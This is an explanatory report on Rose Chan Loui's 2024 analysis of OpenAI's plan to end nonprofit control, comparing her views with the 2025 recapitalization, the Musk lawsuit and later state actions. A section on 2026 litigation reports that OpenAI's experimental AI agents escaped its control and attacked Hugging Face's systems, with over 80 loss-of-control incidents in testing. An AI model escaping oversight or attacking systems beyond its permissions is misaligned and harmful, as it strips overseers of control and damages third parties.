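# Rose Chan Loui's 2024 assessment of OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

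## The interview and the structure it examined

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 the charity set up a business subsidiary that investors could fund and employees could hold stakes in, but the charity's board kept the legal power to direct it. In September 2024 news leaked that OpenAI's leaders wanted to end this arrangement, leaving the charity as a minority shareholder and the business independent of its control. A charity's directors cannot simply give away what the charity owns, so the plan raised questions about who could stop it and what the charity should get in return. Few people outside nonprofit law could answer them.

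Rose Chan Loui was one of those few. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published a podcast interview on 27 November 2024 in which she and the host, Rob Wiblin, discussed the plan for about eighty minutes. OpenAI gave up the plan's central element in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring that October, so what she said can now be compared with what happened.

Chan Loui is the founding executive director of the Lowell Milken Center on Philanthropy and Nonprofits at UCLA's law school. According to UCLA Law's *Rose Chan Loui*, she spent her earlier career advising nonprofits and handling tax disputes, and co-founded the tax controversy group at the accounting firm Deloitte. In keeping with that background, she spoke with confidence about charity boards and state regulators, but told Wiblin that she was no expert on valuing companies. Wiblin made several of the strongest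 arguments himself, and she agreed with or amended them.

She had already written about OpenAI that year with two colleagues, Ellen Aprill and Jill Horwitz. Their paper, "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries", grew out of the events of November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned five days later. In a summary of the paper, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), they complained that the press had focused on Altman when the story was about a charity. They wrote that if the directors fired him because they could no longer supervise him, the directors were doing their job. They expected protecting the charity to be "a heroic task" against such large incentives to profit, and doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could do much to help. By November 2024 Chan Loui was more hopeful, because officials in California and Delaware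 had begun asking OpenAI questions.

### From the charity down to the operating company

The 2019 structure had four layers. OpenAI, Inc., the Delaware nonprofit, was at the top. It owned a small company called OpenAI GP LLC, whose only role was to exercise the nonprofit's control over the layers below. ("GP" stands for general partner, the partner who manages a limited partnership while the others supply money.) The general partner ran the third layer, a holding partnership in which the nonprofit, the employees and some early investors had interests. This partnership held most of the fourth layer, the operating company, which the general partner also managed. Microsoft invested in the operating company. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* still describes essentially the same structure in September 2025.

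Even specialists could not see all of OpenAI's structure. Chan Loui believed that newer investors had invested through other subsidiaries. She also pointed out that OpenAI's website had called Microsoft a "minority owner" until December 2023, when OpenAI changed the description to say that Microsoft had only an interest in profits. She suspected that antitrust inquiries had prompted the change.

Neither Chan Loui nor Wiblin faulted OpenAI for building a business under the charity. She said OpenAI had raised about $130 million of the $1 billion it had hoped for, and OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions for computing and staff. Charities often own businesses. Her example was a spaghetti factory that pays tax on its earnings and passes the rest to its charitable parent. OpenAI seemed different to her because of the amount of outside money, which she said had engulfed the nonprofit.

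### Five protections

Chan Loui counted five features that she thought OpenAI had designed to protect the charity's purpose:

1. The nonprofit's board controlled every entity below it.
2. The board had to serve the nonprofit's purpose, which OpenAI described in public as the development of broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most work.
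3. A majority of the directors had to be independent, which OpenAI took to mean that they held no equity in it.
4. Returns to investors and employees stopped at a profit cap, and everything above the cap went to the nonprofit.
5. Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft and the other investors had no right to profits from it or to the intellectual property, and the nonprofit's board decided when that moment had come.

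Some of these points were firmer than others. The second depends on how the nonprofit's purpose is worded. Chan Loui quoted the Delaware certificate of incorporation, under which the nonprofit exists to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public. Five months later, Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, gave the purpose in the articles as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. Either OpenAI changed the text in between or she was reading a superseded version. Raising money for research can go a long way towards satisfying the wording she quoted, but it is harder to satisfy the open letter's wording that way. She relied on the first wording when she told Wiblin that the 2019 restructuring had complied with the charity's purpose.

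A loophole in the independence rule let Altman count as independent while running the business, because he held no equity at the time. Chan Loui and her interviewer both thought this stretched the meaning of "independent." But OpenAI had also promised in 2019 that directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Chan Loui did not mention this strength of the rule.

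Chan Loui appears to have been mistaken when she said that Microsoft's returns were capped at 100 times its investment. OpenAI had set that multiple for its first round of investors. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to OpenAI, Microsoft was not among them and later investors would have different caps. A forum note, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, adds that OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor, and that Altman spoke of "single digits" in 2021. If Microsoft's cap was lower, profits would start to reach the nonprofit sooner than she assumed, which affects the value of the nonprofit's stake.

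The AGI clause depended on how AGI was defined, and Chan Loui doubted that anyone agreed on a definition. She paraphrased it as AI smarter than human intelligence, while OpenAI defines it more narrowly as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under either definition, the power to declare that AGI had been reached was valuable, because the nonprofit stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft stood to lose.

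### The plan of autumn 2024

Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) first reported the plan. The business would become a benefit corporation outside the nonprofit board's control, and the nonprofit would keep a minority stake. OpenAI also wanted to lift the cap on investors' returns, and Altman would receive equity for the first time. All of this came from unnamed sources, who said lawyers and shareholders were still working on the details.

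A week later OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round that valued it at $157 billion. Chan Loui told Wiblin that OpenAI would have to return this money if it failed to convert within two years, and Wiblin said it sounded like investors were holding the business hostage. Journalists described slightly looser terms, which still put pressure on OpenAI but did not make a refund automatic. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors "can ask for their money back" after two years without the change, and ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reported that some of them could renegotiate instead.

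OpenAI published its own account of the plan on 27 December 2024, a month after the interview, and confirmed the main point of her description. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024), while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed the change because investors at this scale wanted conventional shares.

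People misleadingly called this plan a "conversion". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* explains that a charity can never turn into something else. It can sell its assets, but the proceeds must stay dedicated to charity, as the assets were. Much of the interview therefore concerns price.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

The business was to become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that names some public benefit in its founding document. A charity's directors have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to act for the charity's stated purpose. Horwitz stated in Fortune (2024) that when the charitable and for-profit sides of a mixed venture conflict, the charitable purpose "must always win out". Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets no such ranking for a PBC's directors,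 who must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit.

Chan Loui called the PBC's public-benefit goal "aspirational". She cautioned that this was not her field, but said she understood that a PBC files a yearly report on the good it has done. She added that people saw this as more of a public relations move. Wiblin concluded that OpenAI would merely be giving itself permission not to maximise profits.

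The statute partly supports this. The report is due every two years, not every year, and goes to stockholders. It must state the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and facts about how well the company met them. But the company doesn't have to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it, and an unpublished report has little public relations value. Wiblin's interpretation also goes too far, because the statute makes balancing mandatory.

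The two of them had the stronger argument on enforcement, though. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. They owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement (for a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less). At OpenAI's valuation at the time, 2% came to about $3.1 billion. A member of the public who thought OpenAI had neglected humanity's interests could not have brought such a case.

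The change would also have affected the business's own legal duties more than the interview suggests. Under the 2019 agreements, both the business and the charity that controlled it had to put the mission first, even if investors lost their whole stake. In a later letter, Not for Private Gain argued that a PBC's directors would have no such primary duty unless OpenAI wrote one into the new company's certificate. So moving to a PBC would have weakened the mission's legal standing even if the nonprofit had kept control.

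### $19 million beside $157 billion

When Wiblin brought up the nonprofit's lack of resources, Chan Loui said it had about $19 million in assets in 2022, while its subsidiary was worth $156 or $157 billion. It looked to her as if the tail were wagging the dog. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* confirm her asset figure, listing $18.8 million, which means the subsidiary was worth more than 8,000 times the nonprofit's assets.

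The comparison needs care because the $19 million leaves out the value of the nonprofit's interest in the business. It measures what the board could spend on its own lawyers, bankers and staff, which is what matters in a negotiation. Chan Loui guessed that the nonprofit had "an employee or two", and OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 reports two. Altman signed that return as the nonprofit's president and chief executive two weeks before the interview appeared.

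Wiblin described the directors as part-time volunteers, though he was unsure whether anyone paid them. The filings show no pay for the outside directors for 2023. For 2024 they show $140,000 for the chair, Bret Taylor, and similar sums for several others, all from related organisations rather than the nonprofit. Neither speaker could have seen the 2024 filing. It makes the board's position look weaker than they thought, because the money evidently came from the part of the organisation that the directors were meant to supervise.

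### Her judgments, and what happened next

Chan Loui hedged a good deal, but she committed herself to enough that later events can test her:

- The action would be with the states' attorneys general, the chief legal officers who enforce charities' duties for the public, and not with the federal tax authority.
- OpenAI would probably settle with them before anyone went to court.
- A court that found the deal unfair would make OpenAI pay the nonprofit more, and would not order it to keep the existing structure.
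- The nonprofit could not go on controlling a business that depended so heavily on outside investors.
- No payment could fully make up for the loss of control, an argument that Wiblin made first and she adopted.
- Once separated, the nonprofit would resemble an ordinary corporate foundation.
- The figures she was hearing for its compensation ran from $37 billion to about $80 billion, and it deserved something extra for giving up control.
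- OpenAI was too short of cash to pay mostly in money, so the nonprofit would do best with a mixture of cash and shares.

The main events of the following year ran as follows:

- 2 October 2024: OpenAI announces the $6.6 billion round.
- 27 November 2024: 80,000 Hours publishes the interview.
- 27 December 2024: OpenAI sets out its plan for a PBC that would control the business.
- February 2025: Elon Musk, an early donor, bids $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, as posts by the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits (2025) record.
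- April 2025: the signatories of *Not for Private Gain* ask both attorneys general to oppose the plan.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control, a reversal that Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) describes as leaving Altman "only partway toward his goal".
- Between May and October 2025: OpenAI states that the nonprofit's stake will exceed $100 billion.
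- 27 October 2025: OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) conclude a memorandum of understanding on the restructuring.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces the completed recapitalization, an exchange of the old capped profit rights for ordinary shares, which, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, leaves the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of a new PBC called OpenAI Group.

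## The attorneys general and others who could challenge the plan

A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors sell something too cheaply. Its beneficiaries usually can't sue either, because the law leaves that to the attorney general, who acts on their behalf. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). So the 2024 plan depended heavily on two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California.

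### Two states and the tax authority

According to Chan Loui, the attorney general of Delaware, the nonprofit's legal home, oversees how it governs itself. The attorney general of California, where it operates and keeps most of its assets, makes sure those assets stay in charitable use. The Internal Revenue Service also had an interest, but she doubted that it had lost much tax revenue. As far as outsiders could tell, the business had made no profit, so it might have owed nothing even as an ordinary company. In March 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, she added that the for-profit subsidiary would have to pay tax on income from commercial products such as ChatGPT anyway.

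The division of authority between California and Delaware is less clear than this. Bonta claims authority to supervise out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI's. Critics who petitioned him to act also raised the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that the law of a corporation's home state governs its dealings with its own directors. If the doctrine applies, Delaware law decides whether OpenAI's directors failed in their duties, even though the assets are in California. In a May letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) mentioned this dispute and the one over the extent of his authority in a footnote, but set both aside. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the two sides signed in October, defines the directors' duties by Delaware law but sends disputes to a court in San Francisco.

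Chan Loui expected most of the action to be in California because Delaware's regulators were known as "pretty hands-off", so Delaware's questions to OpenAI had surprised her. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, seven weeks before the interview came out. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, to analyse the deal. Jennings also filed a brief in Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta, whom Musk had named in the same suit, had asked to be dismissed from it, as MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported. His motion relied partly on the states' constitutional immunity from suits in federal court, so it doesn't show that he cared less about the restructuring.

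In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said California's own inquiry had lasted a year and a half. Taken literally, that would mean it began about five months before the plan leaked. The California and Delaware offices coordinated, and it is hard to say that either led, so Chan Loui underestimated Delaware's role.

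### Who else could sue

Wiblin asked who else could object if the nonprofit accepted an absurdly low price. Chan Loui named two possibilities. The first was a donor. Musk was already trying this, claiming that OpenAI had misrepresented itself when he gave it money and that this gave him standing, the legal right to bring the case. The second was an organisation with a special interest in the charity's purpose but no direct economic interest, such as an AI research group. She said that an attorney general who did not want to litigate could appoint such a group. She gave the example of a Hawaii court that allowed a group of neighbours to defend a trust against a plan to put a food concession on its property.

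The Hawaii example doesn't fit Chan Loui's description, because the attorney general there opposed the neighbours and can hardly have appointed them. She had merged two procedures, which she separated in the March 2025 interview. In the first, an attorney general grants a private party "relator status", which lets that party bring the state's case under the state's supervision. California rarely does this, and the cases she had seen were mostly disputes about holding government office. The second is special-interest standing, which a court can grant. The court considers whether the attorney general is failing to act, whether the charity's assets would otherwise go unprotected, whether the alleged misconduct is serious, and whether the remedy would serve the charity's purposes.

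Wiblin pointed out that if OpenAI persuaded the attorneys general to accept a weak deal, a judge who disliked it might still let someone else argue on the public's behalf. Chan Loui agreed that this was possible, though courts seldom do it.

Chan Loui explained that California lets only certain parties sue over a breach of charitable trust: the attorney general, the corporation or one of its members, an officer, a director, and anyone with a contractual, property or "reversionary" interest in the assets. A reversionary interest is a right to get a gift back if the charity misuses it. Musk had left OpenAI's board, so he had to show that his donations came with an enforceable agreement, which ordinary gifts don't.

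### Musk's lawsuit

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in northern California, refused Musk's request to block the restructuring before a trial. She thought it about as likely as not that his emails with OpenAI's founders had created a contract or trust, but she offered to hear that part of the case early, in the autumn of 2025. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, she wrote that if a trust existed, she saw "no inequity" in ordering OpenAI to keep its structure while the case moved quickly, because Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves.

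Chan Loui welcomed the judge's concern but found her analysis confusing. Chan Loui said that OpenAI is not a charitable trust, and that its assets were charitable because of its commitments to the public, not because of anything Musk expected. Those commitments were also why OpenAI had to register in California. On her reading, the assets would be just as protected if Musk lost on standing, provided that someone with standing brought a challenge. She thought it "very plausible" that the judge was signalling to the attorneys general to step in.

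The order also made one of Chan Loui's 2024 predictions look less certain. She had expected courts to raise the price rather than forbid the restructuring, because the directors were in a difficult position and had not clearly breached their duty. Wiblin added that judges would hesitate to claim they knew better than the board how to pursue the mission. Just over three months later, a federal judge said she might freeze the structure until trial. She did not impose the freeze, which would have been much less drastic than a permanent ban.

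The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, as the Associated Press (2026) reported, six months after OpenAI had completed the recapitalization. By then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk was seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. The Associated Press put his donations at $38 million, much less than the $100 million Wiblin had guessed in the 2024 interview.

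On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that jurors found the statute of limitations barred both claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. They therefore never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff counted against him.

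OpenAI's lawyers had argued at trial that Musk's donations came without conditions. The jury did not decide that either. It answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk dismissed the result and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle there, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

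The case did not test Chan Loui's forecast about remedies. A court would have considered remedies only after finding that OpenAI had wronged the charity, and this case never reached such a finding.

### The reversal of May 2025

Chan Loui did not expect a court to make the important decisions. Wiblin described the likely outcome as a deal among the business, the nonprofit and California's attorney general, and she said good lawyers would try to settle. She thought the best result would be an agreement the attorney general could support. But the nonprofit's board, she thought, would first have to show that its position had become untenable because investors would put in no more money while the nonprofit kept control.

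Wiblin was not convinced. He suggested that SoftBank or another investor might accept the old terms even if Microsoft wouldn't, and he thought Bonta's office should ask how true the argument was. The question proved a good one when OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all, while still expecting to raise money.

OpenAI's reasons for changing its mind are only partly known. In the announcement quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, OpenAI said the decision followed "constructive dialogue" with both attorneys general and advice from civic leaders. Jennings's office in Delaware later went further, saying the new plan came after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Bonta said his office had won "concessions" in "extensive negotiations", but he was describing the whole inquiry and didn't tie any of them to the reversal.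 Neither OpenAI's account nor the Delaware office's establishes that either attorney general threatened to sue.

The claim that OpenAI gave in because the attorneys general were about to defeat the plan is an inference. When Wiblin asked Chan Loui about this the day after the announcement, she said it was "hard to know, not being in the room". The speed of the change had surprised her.

Chan Loui gave some credit to *Not for Private Gain*, the open letter of April 2025, which she thought had shown the two attorneys general's offices how many groups were worried. Its signatories, who included three Nobel laureates and Michael Dorff, a leading authority on public benefit corporations, asked the attorneys general to halt the plan, make sure that the nonprofit's board got information and resources, and remove any directors who were undermining the mission. Some California foundations wanted a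 different remedy. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, a coalition argued that Bonta could make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to other nonprofits.

The letter probably mattered, but it can't have started the change. In early March, Chan Loui had already mentioned a Financial Times report that OpenAI might give the nonprofit outsized voting rights, which she and Wiblin connected with Musk's takeover bid. The judge's order also meant that OpenAI's fundraising might remain in doubt until the autumn. Wiblin suggested that the nonprofit's directors had finally looked closely at the plan and balked, and Chan Loui thought investors might simply have wanted certainty. Several of these explanations could be true together, and the sequence of events doesn't show how much each contributed.

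She correctly predicted a negotiated outcome, but she had expected the two sides to negotiate over what the nonprofit should get for giving up control.

### Approval, or a promise not to object

It took almost six more months to turn the May announcement into a finished deal, and the talks widened during that time. After parents blamed OpenAI for their teenage son's suicide, Bonta and Jennings met its lawyers and wrote to the company about how its products affect children, as The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reported. This may be why the California agreement includes a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers, an issue that has little to do with the price or control of a charity.

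OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025. OpenAI and California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October. It contains 21 numbered terms, followed by a clause stating that the attorney general "shall not object". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. It lists eight commitments, most of which also appear in California's terms.

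In the 2024 interview, Chan Loui told Wiblin that the attorneys general "do have to approve it", and he was delighted to hear that they had to give active support. But the rule she cited only requires a charity to give notice, so the charity can go ahead if nobody stops it. One of her two examples, a nonprofit that becomes a for-profit company, fitted OpenAI's plan badly because OpenAI's nonprofit was going to remain a nonprofit. The other, a transaction that affects a significant part of a charity's assets, was much closer.

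The October documents seem to show that OpenAI gave notice and the attorneys general decided not to fight. The memorandum cites California's law on the supervision of charities as the source of Bonta's authority. That law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement cites a rule requiring OpenAI to get a signature. "Approve" was therefore probably too strong, but the practical difference was small, because an attorney general who objected could sue and few investors would want to complete a deal of this size with that lawsuit pending. When Wiblin asked again in May 2025 whether the attorney general had to sign off, Chan Loui said only that the two offices would want "to see the whole thing".

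Most of the terms concern who controls OpenAI Group. Several others give California a continuing role:

- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material cut in its own special rights as a shareholder, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The nonprofit must pay the reasonable cost of any outside experts whom the attorney general hires to review such a change.
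- Members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter. OpenAI must also supply timely information about its operations.

Twenty-one days gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. Bonta's promise depended on OpenAI having told his office everything material and on the nonprofit's own board approving the deal. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing.

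### The lawsuit and subpoena of 2026

In July 2026, experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Two weeks later, California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

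California built this case on general business law. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two laws, the state's unfair competition statute and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly something that harms or endangers the community at large. In the opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models that it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. "Like any business", the state says, AI companies must develop their models safely and lawfully. Bonta could have made much the same accusations against a company with no charity above it. He did not need the October memorandum to make them, and the memorandum did not prevent him from making them, because it reserves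 both sides' rights in any other litigation.

In 2024, Chan Loui took comfort that someone "other than the nonprofit itself", the attorney general, could speak up for it. The same office is now suing the nonprofit, and any penalties the Foundation has to pay will come out of charitable funds that Bonta is also supposed to protect.

The complaint also casts doubt on how well the October arrangements for sharing information have worked. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. If that is accurate, regular meetings have not given California the information it wanted.

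OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

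## Whether the nonprofit could keep control

Chan Loui thought no payment could make up for the nonprofit losing control of OpenAI, but she also thought the nonprofit probably couldn't keep it. OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 tested her doubt about keeping control within six months. Her view that no payment would be enough is harder to test, because it depends on what the nonprofit does with the control it has.

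### Why control seemed irreplaceable

Wiblin was the first to make the case for keeping control, in the 2024 interview on 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit existed to make the arrival of AGI go well, and OpenAI was one of the organisations most likely to build it. He guessed that control gave the board perhaps a 20% chance of directing the major decisions about AGI's arrival, and he doubted that even hundreds of billions of dollars in grants would buy as much influence. Foundations that had tried to steer AI from outside struggled to give away more than a few billion dollars, because few useful projects outside the companies could use more money.

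Chan Loui agreed immediately, and by the end of the interview she was making the argument herself. She said she had been thinking in "dollars and cents", and that Wiblin had led her to see this as a very different nonprofit. In her view, its grants mattered less than its position inside the corporation doing the work, where it could check that the work was safe. She suggested that if it had to give up control, it should at least insist on some voting shares so it could still speak up.

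Neither Wiblin nor Chan Loui thought this settled whether the nonprofit should sell. Wiblin pointed out that some technical safety research now needed tens or hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a rich foundation could do more than it could have five years earlier. Chan Loui added that a truly independent nonprofit could back a different company, such as the one started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, if that company looked safer.

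The argument also depends on the board being able to use its legal power. Wiblin conceded that directors might reasonably think they had already lost real control and prefer cash. In May 2025, again on 80,000 Hours, Chan Loui said the failed attempt to fire Altman had shown the structure's weaknesses. Her biggest question was whether directors would get full and candid information about how the company was developing its technology.

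### Would investors pay while the nonprofit stayed?

Chan Loui's case against the nonprofit keeping control rested on OpenAI's constant need for new investment. If investors withheld it while the nonprofit kept control, OpenAI might run out of money or lose the race to a rival such as Anthropic or Google, which would defeat the purpose of keeping control. She said investors had accepted the original terms when OpenAI was a startup with vague prospects, but could now see how much money was at stake.

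When Wiblin objected that SoftBank might still accept the old terms, Chan Loui found the idea interesting and added that OpenAI could look beyond technology companies to financial investors. Wiblin also saw it as ironic that the nonprofit had so little money when it could give up 1% of the business and use the proceeds to hire a serious staff. But he thought the business and its investors didn't want a nonprofit with ideas of its own.

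Another weak point in her argument is her description of the nonprofit's purpose. In 2024 she told Wiblin that the purpose was to develop AGI, so losing the funding would mean failing at it. But when Wiblin suggested in May 2025 that the board might reasonably loosen its control to keep OpenAI competitive, she objected that this was "not its purpose". If the purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it, then falling behind is a serious setback but not necessarily a failure. In its charter, OpenAI even promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Chan Loui doubted that OpenAI would ever do this.

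OpenAI soon tested her claim about investors. When it announced its reversal, Altman said the revised structure was enough to raise money, and he was right. SoftBank had led a commitment of up to $40 billion that spring. According to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring. OpenAI did so with the nonprofit still in control. In March 2026 it secured $122 billion, more than 18 times the size of the 2024 round, at a valuation of about $852 billion. By June, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), it had filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing.

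So investors did not need the nonprofit to give up control altogether, but they did not accept the old terms either. SoftBank, Wiblin's example of a more flexible investor, made its investment conditional on new terms.

Judging by what OpenAI gave up and what it kept, investors probably cared mainly about getting ordinary shares without a profit cap. Chan Loui's 2024 remark that investors wouldn't bother to argue about a cap they never expected to reach is some evidence for this. In May 2025 she speculated that OpenAI had tried to remove the nonprofit's control as part of tidying up the economic side, when it could have done that and left the nonprofit in control.

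Two things weaken the inference. OpenAI lifted the caps and narrowed the nonprofit's control in the same transaction, so outsiders cannot tell what investors would have paid for uncapped shares under the fuller control of 2019. Investors may also have tolerated the nonprofit because they expected it to interfere very little. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that the leading AI companies all resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests, whatever their legal structure, because they need so much capital. If that is true of OpenAI, its investors had little reason to fear the nonprofit's formal powers.

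### Control without a majority of the shares

In May 2025, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would stay in control but did not explain how. Chan Loui was encouraged, but asked, "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" She noticed that OpenAI called the nonprofit a "large" shareholder and had avoided promising it a majority. Wiblin worried that the nonprofit, which could instruct the business directly as general partner, might be able to do little more as a shareholder than try to get the chief executive fired.

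Chan Loui said that control need not depend on ownership. The nonprofit could hold special shares with extra voting power, or sign a contract letting it veto decisions about how OpenAI developed its technology. She thought a contract might work better, because the nonprofit could then sell shares and keep its rights. In return for this control, she was willing to give up the profit caps. If OpenAI and its investors would not accept even that, she said, they didn't intend to develop AGI in the way they claimed.

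The October 2025 agreements used both methods. The nonprofit came out with 26% of the ordinary shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, so its control rests on other rights:

- **Class N stock.** These special shares give the nonprofit the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the power to remove them.
- **A mission-only duty on safety.** When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests, as a PBC's directors normally must.
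- **The Safety and Security Committee.** This committee of the nonprofit's board reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require changes or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- **Approval of key changes.** OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its mission, sell or merge material assets, amend its governance guidelines, or create new stock that votes on directors. It also needs consent to issue more Class N stock or to amend its charter to the nonprofit's detriment.

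The agreements also address Chan Loui's worry about information. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the nonprofit gets access to OpenAI Group's research, models and employees. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

These rights also matter to the attorneys general. Chan Loui had pointed out in May that they would be able to monitor the business only through the nonprofit after the restructuring. If the nonprofit cannot direct OpenAI Group, the attorneys general achieve little by ordering the nonprofit to do its duty.

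Chan Loui does not seem to have published an assessment of the final terms. Those terms gave the nonprofit much of what she had asked for on safety decisions, but she had also wanted the nonprofit to have its own experts and had suggested that an outside body might appoint some of its directors.

OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". He argued that the business and the nonprofit share a mission, and that the nonprofit will have more to spend on it as the company grows. The comparison with the industry has some merit, since Google, for example, is an ordinary for-profit corporation with no charity choosing its directors. But the nonprofit lost a good deal of the control it had under OpenAI's earlier structure.

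### Where the nonprofit's control runs out

Campaigners who had opposed the restructuring gave the most detailed account of that loss. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "significant downgrade" from the old management-level control, though a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan. The campaigners were disappointed that the mission-only duty does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

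Only the nonprofit can appoint directors, but both it and a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them. Shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that investors could use this power against directors who took the mission too seriously.

The investors' power to remove directors would be hard to use. The nonprofit's own shares count in the vote, so if it voted all 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement. But its protection will weaken if new share issues reduce its stake, and directors who know that investors can remove them may become more cautious even if no one calls a vote.

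A more serious problem is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The others would have to judge their own performance when deciding whether to replace OpenAI Group's board. If their main loyalty is to the company, the campaigners argued, the power to appoint and remove its directors is "effectively meaningless" as a safeguard for the mission. It would mostly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

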